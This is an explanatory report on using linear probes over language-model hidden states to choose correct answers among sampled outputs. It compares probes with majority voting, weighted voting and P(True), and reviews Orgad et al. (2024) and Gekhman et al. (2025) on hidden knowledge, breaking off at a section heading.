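# Probes on hidden states for choosing the correct answer among samples

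## Sampling several answers and reading the model's hidden states

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and under the usual settings it selects each token partly at random. Ten runs on the same mathematics problem will therefore often produce several different answers, some right and some wrong. One way to choose among them without knowing the solution is to use the model's hidden states, the long vectors of numbers that its layers compute as it generates text. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn from examples to estimate from these vectors whether an answer is correct. A program then scores every sampled answer with the probe and returns the one with the highest score.

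Probes are appealing mostly because they take little compute. The common alternative is to have a second large language model read and grade each answer, whereas a probe can consist of a few thousand numbers and uses vectors that the generator (the model producing the answers) has already computed. Researchers disagree about how often a probe picks out the right answer and how often it only separates easy questions from hard ones.

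### Temperature

At every step, the generator computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where z_i is its logit and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1. The first has a 73% probability at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding, and it produces the same answer on every run. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so one different word early in a solution can lead to a different method and a different result.

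People who want many samples usually set the temperature T between 0.7 and 1.0, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The best setting depends on the number of guesses per problem. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used T = 0 for one guess and T = 0.7 for a hundred, which they found by trial to work best.

### Choosing among N samples

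Suppose a generator is asked ten times how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24, because 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 and (3+1)(2+1)(1+1) = 24. Four samples reach 24. Five multiply the exponents without first adding one to each and get 6, and one gets the factorization wrong and answers 30. A scorer, such as a probe, then gives each sample a number between 0 and 1. The scores below are invented for the example.

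| Final answer | Samples | Scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (wrong) | 5 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 24 (correct) | 4 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 2.50 |
| 30 (wrong) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, ignores the scores and returns the most frequent answer, which is 6. Best-of-N selection returns the answer of the highest-scoring sample, which is 30. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of the samples that gave each answer and returns the answer with the largest sum, which is 24. Oracle accuracy, or pass@N, is the share of questions for which at least one of the N samples is correct. This question counts as a success because four samples are correct. No selector can exceed oracle accuracy, because it can only return answers that the generator produced.

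Majority voting is a strong alternative to probes. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. Given enough samples, voting selects the correct answer even if the model produces it only 30% of the time, as long as every wrong answer is less common. The vote fails in the divisor example because too many of the mistakes agree. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare for equality, so it doesn't work for essays, where best-of-N selection still applies.

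Weighting votes by score can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question with two possible answers and a generator that is right 60% of the time. Plain voting needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than ten suffice if correct answers carry twice the weight of incorrect ones. The paper's method gives a sample with score s a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is an adjustable constant. When τ is near zero, the top-scoring sample outweighs all the rest, and the method becomes best-of-N selection. It becomes plain majority voting when τ is very large, because every sample then counts the same.

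Weighted voting can also choose a wrong answer even when the scores rank the samples perfectly. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example with five samples in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. Four samples share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the one correct sample scores 2. Best-of-N selection would choose the correct sample, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

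On real benchmarks, the accuracy of these rules can differ by several percentage points. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, drew 32 samples per question from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and scored them with a smaller language model that they had trained to grade solutions. On AIME 2025, a hard high-school mathematics competition, a single sample was right 51.9% of the time, best-of-N selection 60.8%, majority voting 66.6% and weighted voting 68.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, best-of-N selection scored 63.9%, slightly above majority voting at 63.5%, and weighted voting again led with 65.0%. As they point out, to improve on majority voting, a scorer has to select the majority answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Even a scorer that performs much better than chance can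 fail to do this.

### Hidden states by layer and token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector for the token, mixes in information from earlier tokens and outputs an updated vector. That output is called the hidden state, and each one is identified by its layer and token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examined two models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. That version has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. A 500-token solution therefore produces 16,000 vectors, or about 65 million numbers, and anyone building a probe has to decide which of them to read.

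The choice of layer makes fairly little difference. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tried all the layers of several models and found that those from the middle onwards often gave the best results. The choice of token matters more, because a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. At the last token of the question, the hidden state is therefore the same for all samples. A probe that reads that position can estimate how likely the generator is to succeed on the question, but it must give every sample the same score. To choose among samples, the probe has to read a token inside or after the answer, or at least after some of the reasoning.

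### Building a probe

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a now standard method, which starts with questions whose answers are known. They had Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 40 layers, answer 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

Every sampled answer then needs a correctness label, which is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, a program can usually make the comparison. Trivia answers can be spelled in many ways, so Xi and colleagues used another language model to grade them and checked 700 samples by hand. These labels depend only on the final answer, so they also give a 1 to solutions that reach the right number by flawed reasoning, which Cobbe and colleagues noted some do.

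For each sample one stores a hidden state h. Xi and colleagues compared seven token positions and settled on the last token before the final answer, when the reasoning has ended and the answer has not yet begun. They read it at layer 24. The probe turns this vector into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ then maps the sum w·h + b to a value p between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters.

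Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimize the cross-entropy loss over the training samples. A correct answer adds −log p to the loss, and an incorrect one adds −log(1 − p). A correct answer scored at 0.88 adds 0.13, while one scored at 0.12 adds 2.12, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. Xi and colleagues also penalize large weights, which is called regularization, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in the training data. The generator's weights stay fixed. Some researchers replace the linear formula with a small neural network or decision trees, and a few fit probes without any labels, but the procedure above is the common one.

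A probe must be tested on questions absent from its training data. Holding out only some answers to each question is not enough, because answers to the same question have similar hidden states. If seven of ten answers to a question are used for training and three for testing, the probe can do well on the three by identifying the question and reproducing its success rate from training. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) therefore split their data by problem in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, so that no problem has solutions in both sets. Azaria and Mitchell went further and tested on topics absent from training. Xi and colleagues chose the layer and penalty strength on separate validation questions, because choosing them on the test questions would inflate the result.

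After that, the generator produces N answers to a new question, and the program computes p for each and returns the answer with the highest p. The extra work per answer is one multiplication per probe weight. But the method requires access to the hidden states, which companies that offer their models only through a text interface do not provide.

Since σ always rises with its input and b is the same for every sample, the ranking of two samples i and j depends only on the sign of w·(h_i − h_j). Anything the two hidden states share cancels out, and samples of the same question share a lot, including its subject and much of what marks it as easy or hard. These shared parts are still very useful in training because most correct answers come from easy questions, so a w that measures difficulty already lowers the loss considerably. A probe can therefore reach low loss on samples pooled across questions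 while learning very little about which of ten answers to the same question to prefer.

### Two ways to compute AUROC

Most papers on probes report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In pooled AUROC, the two answers can come from any questions. In within-question AUROC, both must come from the same question, which excludes questions whose samples are all correct or all incorrect.

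An example from Zhou and colleagues makes the difference plain. Question A has nine correct samples out of ten, and question B has one correct sample out of ten. A scorer gives every answer to A a 1 and every answer to B a 0. Together there are ten correct and ten incorrect answers, which makes 100 pairs:

- 81 pairs match a correct answer to A with an incorrect answer to B, and the correct one scores higher in all of them.
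- 18 pairs lie within one question, nine in A and nine in B. All are ties and together count as 9.
- One pair matches the correct answer to B with the incorrect answer to A, and the incorrect one scores higher.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, which many papers would report as a strong result. The within-question AUROC is 0.5. The scorer gives all ten answers to a question the same score, so selection is a random pick, which is right 90% of the time on A and 10% on B. Average accuracy is 50%, the same as taking one sample per question, although oracle accuracy is 100%.

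Orgad and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA for a probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the question in Mistral-7b-instruct. This probe cannot rank samples, because it gives every answer to the same question the same score. AUROC pooled across questions barely reflects this failure, since few of the pairs it compares come from the same question. With 1,000 questions and ten samples each, each answer shares its question with only nine of the 9,999 others. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, about 99% of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers came from different questions.

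A well-calibrated score can also be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for other values. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size. If the scorer in the example gave every answer to A a 0.9 and every answer to B a 0.1, its ECE would be zero, but it would give no reason to choose one answer to A over another. Taubenfeld and colleagues saw the same problem across nine models and four datasets. Of the four kinds of confidence score they compared, the best calibrated had an ECE of 0.005 but ranked the correct answer higher in only 52.2% of same-question pairs, and it helped weighted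 voting least. The one that helped most had an ECE of 0.030 and ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly. Xi and colleagues' probe was also well calibrated and had a high pooled AUROC, but it selected answers about as well as majority voting.

Within-question AUROC is more relevant, but it still differs from selection accuracy. In the divisor example, each of the four correct samples outscores five of the six incorrect ones, for a within-question AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83. Best-of-N selection still returns a wrong answer, because it picks the highest-scoring sample, which is the sixth incorrect one.

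### Other ways to score an answer

A probe has to compete with several other scores, all of which can feed best-of-N selection or a weighted vote.

A reward model is a separately trained model, usually a large language model, that reads an answer as text and scores it. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden-state scoring with six reward models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters.

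Verbalized confidence is the level of confidence the generator outputs when prompted for it, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. Xi and colleagues found that these outputs were strongly overconfident on factual questions.

P(True) is the probability that the generator assigns to the token "True" when a prompt shows it a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. The version used by Taubenfeld and colleagues adds only about 20 prompt tokens and one output token, and it improved their weighted vote more than any other score they tried. Small models may be unable to judge answers this way at all. For Qwen3-1.7B, *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.47 over 192,512 answers, slightly worse than chance.

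Token probabilities can be used to score answers without an extra prompt, by averaging the probabilities that the generator gave to the tokens it wrote, or a related measure of how concentrated its predictions were. Wang and colleagues found these averages so similar across samples that weighting votes by them changed almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures on five recent models and found average within-question AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.62.

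### Where the idea came from

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used most of the selection procedure in 2021. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each as correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a scorer on the labels. At test time, they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score. Their scorer, which would now be called a reward model, was a full language model of the GPT-3 family that took the text of the solutions as input.

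A year later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which tested whether a model could judge its own answers. With models of up to 52 billion parameters, answers that received a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. On short-answer tasks, the judgments improved when the prompt also listed several of the model's other samples. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of the model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly, using labels from 30 sampled answers per question. On TriviaQA, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.864 at separating questions the model mostly got right from the rest. It resembles a probe, but they fine-tuned the entire model along with it, and it cannot choose between answers to the same question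 because its input doesn't include an answer.

Azaria and Mitchell left the language model unchanged and trained a small network, with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, on the 4,096 activations of one of the model's layers. Their dataset had 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. On topics left out of training, the network labelled between 71% and 83% of statements correctly on average, depending on the language model, while prompting one of those models with a few worked examples gave results barely above chance. They suggested that a system could use the classifier to delete a false statement and generate a new one, which comes close to best-of-N selection. But the statements in their main test came from tables of facts and from ChatGPT, and the classifier judged each one by itself, so their accuracy figures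 do not show whether the same signal could separate a right answer from a wrong one when the same model gave both in reply to the same question.

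## Choosing among thirty answers with an error detector (Orgad et al., 2024)

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe to detect errors. They drew thirty answers to each question and returned the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025, and it made this way of choosing answers widely known.

The generators were Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. These models are small and old by late-2026 standards. Error-detecting probes have since worked on larger models, though results vary. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.977 for a model with 72 billion parameters but only 0.669 for one with 7 billion. These figures measure error detection, not how well the probes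 choose among sampled answers.

### Exact answer tokens

A model asked for the capital of Connecticut might answer "Hartford" and then describe the city. A probe at the last token would then read a hidden state computed many words after the answer. Orgad and colleagues instead probe the "exact answer tokens", which they define as the tokens whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what follows. In this example, those are the tokens that spell "Hartford".

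A program first has to find these tokens. Simple search rules are enough for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, such as trivia, the program looks for the reference answer in the response and takes its tokens if it is there. Otherwise it gives Mistral-7b-instruct the question, the response and a few worked examples, and asks it to copy out the short answer. The program checks that the copied text occurs in the response, and makes up to five attempts. Orgad and colleagues dropped the questions where this failed, so that a failed extraction could not serve as a clue that the answer was wrong.

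This procedure relies on the reference answer, which isn't available once the system is in use. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". They read the last token of the first sentence instead, which worked better in their tests than the last token of the response. A language model can also largely avoid the problem by extracting the answer from every response, right or wrong. When Orgad and colleagues had each generator extract its own answers from 1,000 trivia responses, between 95% and 99% of the attempts succeeded. But this adds a language model call for every sample, which offsets part of the compute the probe saves.

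The probe is a logistic regression trained on one greedy answer per question. Its accuracy follows a consistent pattern across token positions. It is high right after the question, falls as the response is generated, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and rises again, but less, near the end. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the last exact answer token and 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best score based on the generator's output, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, reached 0.75.

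The gains were similar on two other datasets. On Math, a set of arithmetic word problems, the AUROC rose from 0.74 at the last token to 0.92 at the exact answer. On Winobias, where the model has to decide which of two professions in a sentence a pronoun refers to, it rose from 0.82 to 0.92. The choice of token mattered much less for Llama3-8b-instruct on TriviaQA, where the AUROC went from 0.81 to 0.83.

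These tests used only one answer per question, so all of these AUROCs are pooled across questions. Even the AUROC of 0.92 doesn't measure how well the probe would choose among several answers to the same question.

### Thirty samples per question

Orgad and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each question at temperature 1. They stopped at thirty because the share of questions with at least one correct answer levelled off around there, and they avoided lower temperatures because these generally gave less truthful answers. They chose among the answers with their existing probe, which was trained to detect errors, so its training data never included two answers to the same question. They compared its choice with the greedy answer, a random sample and the majority answer.

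The table gives the accuracy of each rule. The last column is the probe's AUROC at the last exact answer token minus the AUROC of the best output-based score (a token probability, a logit or P(True)). These differences were calculated for this report from the full results of Orgad and colleagues.

| Generator | Dataset | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe | AUROC lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
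| Mistral-7b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| | Math | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| | Winobias | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| | Math | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| | Winobias | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7b (base) | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
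| | Math | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| | Winobias | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Llama3-8b (base) | TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| | Math | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| | Winobias | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The probe beats majority voting in nine of the twelve rows, ties in two and loses in one. The gains are largest on Math and Winobias, at up to 21 percentage points. On TriviaQA the gains never exceed 4 points, and for the base version of Mistral-7b the probe does worse than the greedy answer. Xi and colleagues found no real gain over voting on the same dataset with a newer generator.

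Majority voting is the fairer comparison because it uses the same thirty samples. Greedy decoding uses only one answer, and for the base models on Math it is unusually weak, scoring well below a randomly chosen sample. For those models, the probe appears to add 35 to 40 points on Math when compared with greedy decoding, but its gain over majority voting is 8 to 11 points.

The last column may explain why the gains differ. Selection's gain over voting ranges from −3 to 2 points in the four rows where the probe's AUROC lead is 0.06 or less, and from 2 to 21 points in the other eight. So the probe seems to help where the hidden states carry information about correctness that the output probabilities lack. Twelve rows from four related models are weak evidence for this, and Mistral-7b-instruct on Winobias fits the pattern poorly, with a lead of 0.33 and a gain of only 2 points.

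### Where the gains occur

Orgad and colleagues also sorted the questions by the pattern of their thirty answers:

- **A, refuses to answer:** at least half the responses decline.
- **B, consistently correct:** at least half are correct. In B1 all of them are, in B2 only most.
- **C, consistently incorrect:** at least half give the same wrong answer. In C1 the correct answer never appears, and in C2 it appears at least once.
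- **D, two competing answers:** a correct and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, and their counts differ by at most five.
- **E, many answers:** there are more than ten different answers. In E1 the correct one never appears, and in E2 it appears at least once.

These groups can overlap, and they cover 96% of the errors that Mistral-7b-instruct made on TriviaQA. One C2 example asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The generator answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once, and the probe picked Blaenavon. In an example with many answers, the question was who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, and the correct answer, Frederick Forsyth, appeared once among more than twenty other names.

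For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the accuracies by group were as follows.

| Group | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses to answer | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| B1: always correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B2: mostly correct | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| C1: same wrong answer, correct one absent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C2: same wrong answer, correct one present | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
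| D: two competing answers | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| E1: many answers, correct one absent | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E2: many answers, correct one present | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

In the main text, Orgad and colleagues report gains of 30 to 40 points in some cases and list "many answers", labeled E1, among the groups that benefit. That label must be a slip, because no sample in E1 is correct and every selector therefore scores zero, as the appendix confirms. The gain is in E2, where the probe scores 33 points above greedy decoding and 18 above majority voting.

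Questions without any correct sample are still common with newer models. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 150 competition mathematics problems from three open reasoning models. When the majority answer was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the samples 43% of the time.

Majority voting is never right in C2, because that group contains only questions on which a wrong answer took at least half the samples. The probe is right 53% of the time there, but any rule that sometimes departs from the majority will look better than voting on these questions. Even a random pick is right 15% of the time. In B2, where the correct answer holds the majority, voting does best. It is right 99% of the time, compared with 89% for the probe and 83% for a random pick.

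A random pick is therefore the better baseline in both groups. The probe beats it by 38 points in C2 and 6 in B2, so it ranks answers to the same question better than chance. The results for refusals need a similar correction, because at least half of the samples in group A are refusals. Discarding them and picking at random from the rest would at least double the accuracy of a random pick without judging any answer.

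Group D is the cleanest test, since its definition doesn't determine which answer wins the vote. Majority voting is right half the time there, and the probe is right 78% of the time. The probe's advantage varies a lot between generators, however. On TriviaQA, the probe gets 60% in this group and voting 46% for Llama3-8b-instruct, compared with 66% and 53% for its base version. For the base version of Mistral-7b, the probe gets 54% and voting 52%.

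Whether selection pays off overall depends on how common the groups are. Ma and Zhang call it a rescue when a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct one, and a regression when it does the opposite. The change in accuracy is

ΔA = (R − D) / N

where R is the number of rescues, D the number of regressions and N the number of questions. In C2 the probe gains 53 points over voting, and in B2 it loses 10. If there were only these two groups, the probe would come out behind as soon as B2 questions were more than about five times as common as C2 questions. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA as a whole, rescues exceeded regressions by about 4 per 100 questions.

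### Does the generator encode an answer that it rarely gives?

Orgad and colleagues conclude from these results that a model may encode the correct answer internally and still keep generating a wrong one. They suggest this may happen because training to predict likely text favours common answers over true ones, but they did not test this explanation. On their project page, they write more cautiously that the result "hints" that the model knows the right answer.

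The Blaenavon example gives a reason for caution, because the thirty samples contained only two different answers. If the probe gave Caerleon a low score, Blaenavon would win even if the hidden states held nothing specific about Blaenavon. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025), a later study that shares several authors with Orgad et al., points out that, in general, recognizing a wrong answer does not require knowing the right one. A classifier can do well on individual answers just by picking up the model's uncertainty. *Inside-Out* describes the earlier findings as only hinting at hidden knowledge.

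Group E2 is harder to explain this way. With more than ten different answers, rejecting the most common one still leaves many others, yet the probe picks a correct answer 56% of the time, compared with 19% for a random pick. Some of that may come from rejecting several bad answers at once, but the probe must also be separating correct from incorrect answers fairly well, using information in the hidden states.

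It is less clear that the generator's outputs lack this information. The three alternatives to the probe depend only on which answers the generator wrote and how often. Orgad and colleagues did not try selecting the answer with the highest token probability or the highest P(True), although they had measured both as error detectors. For the base version of Mistral-7b on TriviaQA, the lowest token probability within the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.84 for the probe. This gives no reason to think that the model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than its outputs. The probe's lead of 0.10 for Mistral-7b-instruct makes that more plausible, though the lead is in pooled AUROC.

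The probe also learns from thousands of correctness labels for the task, which the generator never had. The training sets contained 10,000 questions for TriviaQA, about 2,000 for Math and about 1,500 for Winobias. All Winobias sentences have much the same form and offer two professions to choose from, so a probe could partly learn to solve the task itself from the vectors for the sentence and the chosen profession. Such a probe would still be useful for selection, but its success would be weaker evidence that the generator had already computed the answer. The cross-dataset tests by Orgad and colleagues are consistent with this concern, since their probes rarely outperformed output probabilities on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on.

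### A diagnostic tool

Orgad and colleagues present selection as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors. However, in an appendix with advice for developers, they recommend resampling and choosing by probe score as one remedy for consistently incorrect answers.

To follow that advice, a developer would have to know which questions are in that group. If 29 of 30 samples agree, the question could belong to B2 or C2, which differ only in whether the common answer is right. Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to predict the groups, but for consistently incorrect answers on TriviaQA, the probes reached an AUROC of only 0.67 with Mistral-7b-instruct. In practice, the selector would have to run on every question, including those in B2, where it does harm.

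One way to limit the harm is to overrule the majority only on strong evidence. Ma and Zhang tried this with a different source of evidence, eight programs that the model wrote to solve the same problem. When they required six programs instead of five to agree on a different answer, regressions fell from 0.67 to zero per 100 cases, while rescues fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. Orgad and colleagues' rule has no such threshold, so it returns the top-scoring answer even if that answer leads by a tiny margin and the other 29 samples all agree on another one.

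## Ranking a thousand answers to measure hidden knowledge (Gekhman et al., 2025)

Orgad and colleagues suggested that a model may encode a correct answer that it rarely gives, but they did not measure how much it encodes. To measure this, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected a thousand answers to each question, ranked them with a probe on the generator's hidden states and by its output probabilities, and compared the rankings. The probe ranked answers better for every model and type of question. It sometimes put the true answer first when the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples.

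### Knowledge as correct ranking

A single answer is a poor test of what a model knows, because it varies with the sampling method and the wording of the question. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is should also accept both "NYC" and "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge by how well a score orders many possible answers. For a question q, let A be the set of correct answers in all their wordings, and W the set of plausible wrong answers. A scoring function S gives every answer a number, and the knowledge score is

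K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

where a is a correct answer and w a wrong one. K is 1 if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. It is almost the same as within-question AUROC, except that a tie earns nothing instead of half a point. Each distinct answer also counts once, however often the generator gives it. The full definition averages K over paraphrases of the question, but the experiments used only one phrasing.

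Full knowledge, written K*, is 1 if K = 1 and 0 otherwise. The average of K* over a dataset is the share of questions on which the ranking is perfect.

K depends on the scoring function as well as the model. An external scoring function may use only the generator's output token probabilities, while an internal one may also use the generator's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function has a higher average K than every external function, by a statistically significant margin. The definition does not require that the model can act on this knowledge.

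### The Volvo B58

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The list for Gemma 2 9B had two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The four scores were as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Length-normalized probability | P(True) | Probe |
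|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The first score is the probability of generating the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores lowest of all, so K is 3/8.

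A product of probabilities shrinks with every extra token. The second score corrects for this by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. This raises "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110, and K falls to 2/8.

With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", but the tie earns nothing. "Volvo" scores higher than two, for a total of 5/8. The generator would almost never write "Volvo Buses", but it rates that answer highly when asked about it.

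The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, though "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group" (0.080 versus 0.065). All six of its scores are below 0.5, so an error detector with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject every answer, including the correct ones. Selection, however, depends only on the order of the scores. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples but "Volvo" did, so best-of-N selection with the probe would have returned "Volvo", whereas selection with P(True) would have returned "BMW Group".

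### Collecting and labelling the answers

Gekhman and colleagues ran the main experiment on the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered about 1,700 test questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata facts. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. These four relations have many possible answers but usually only one correct one, so the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade.

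For each question, Gekhman et al. took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. More samples would have added little. On questions asking for an author, the last 200 samples from Mistral-7B raised the total probability of the answers found so far by only 0.003. The reference answer was missing on 64% of questions, so they added it by hand. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sampled answer was correct, since these had no wrong answers to compare with the correct ones.

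Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger model from a different family, labelled the answers by comparing each one with the reference in a fixed series of steps. In a check against 1,080 human labels, simple string matching found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. The Qwen judge found all of them, but about 9% of the manufacturer answers it accepted were wrong. One wrong label can flip K* between 0 and 1, so the main measure is K, which is less sensitive to such errors.

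### Training the probe on pairs of answers

The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state that the generator computes after reading the question and a proposed answer. Its training set had 2,000 questions, 500 for each relation, and the generator's greedy answer was correct on all of them. Each question contributed the greedy answer as a correct example and a wrong answer taken from 200 further samples at temperature 2, a high setting that makes mistakes more likely.

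A probe trained on one answer per question, like that of Orgad and colleagues, can do well just by measuring how hard the question is, which doesn't help rank answers to the same question. When the training data has one correct and one wrong answer to each question, difficulty is the same for both, so the probe has to find something that differs between them.

Gekhman and colleagues had another reason for choosing questions that the generator got right. If a model has no information about who someone married, its hidden states for the right name and a wrong name probably don't show which is right, so training on that pair would only add noise. They call their approach knowledge-aware probing. It is approximate, because a correct greedy answer can be a lucky guess.

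The pairs introduce another possible shortcut. The correct example is always the generator's greedy answer, and the wrong one is usually an unlikely answer, so the probe could learn to prefer whatever the generator is likely to write. A probe that relied on this alone would rank answers much as output probability does, placing those the generator almost never gives near the bottom. But the trained probe often ranked such answers first.

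### How much better the hidden states rank

The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The same held for K*. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama.

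P(True) was the best external score in every combination. The gap for Llama is small mainly because P(True) worked well for that model. The two scores based on generation probability were much further below the probe, so using only generation probability as a baseline would overstate the model's hidden knowledge.

In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B and 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%, close to that of Llama, which is a quarter of the size. This gives little evidence that the gap shrinks in larger models, though the similarity could also reflect differences in how the two models were trained.

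Gekhman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they tried only one kind of internal function, and a better one might rank more pairs correctly. But the definition of hidden knowledge compares the internal function with the best of all possible external functions, and they tested only three. A better prompt for P(True) could raise the external K and shrink the gap, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%.

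### True answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

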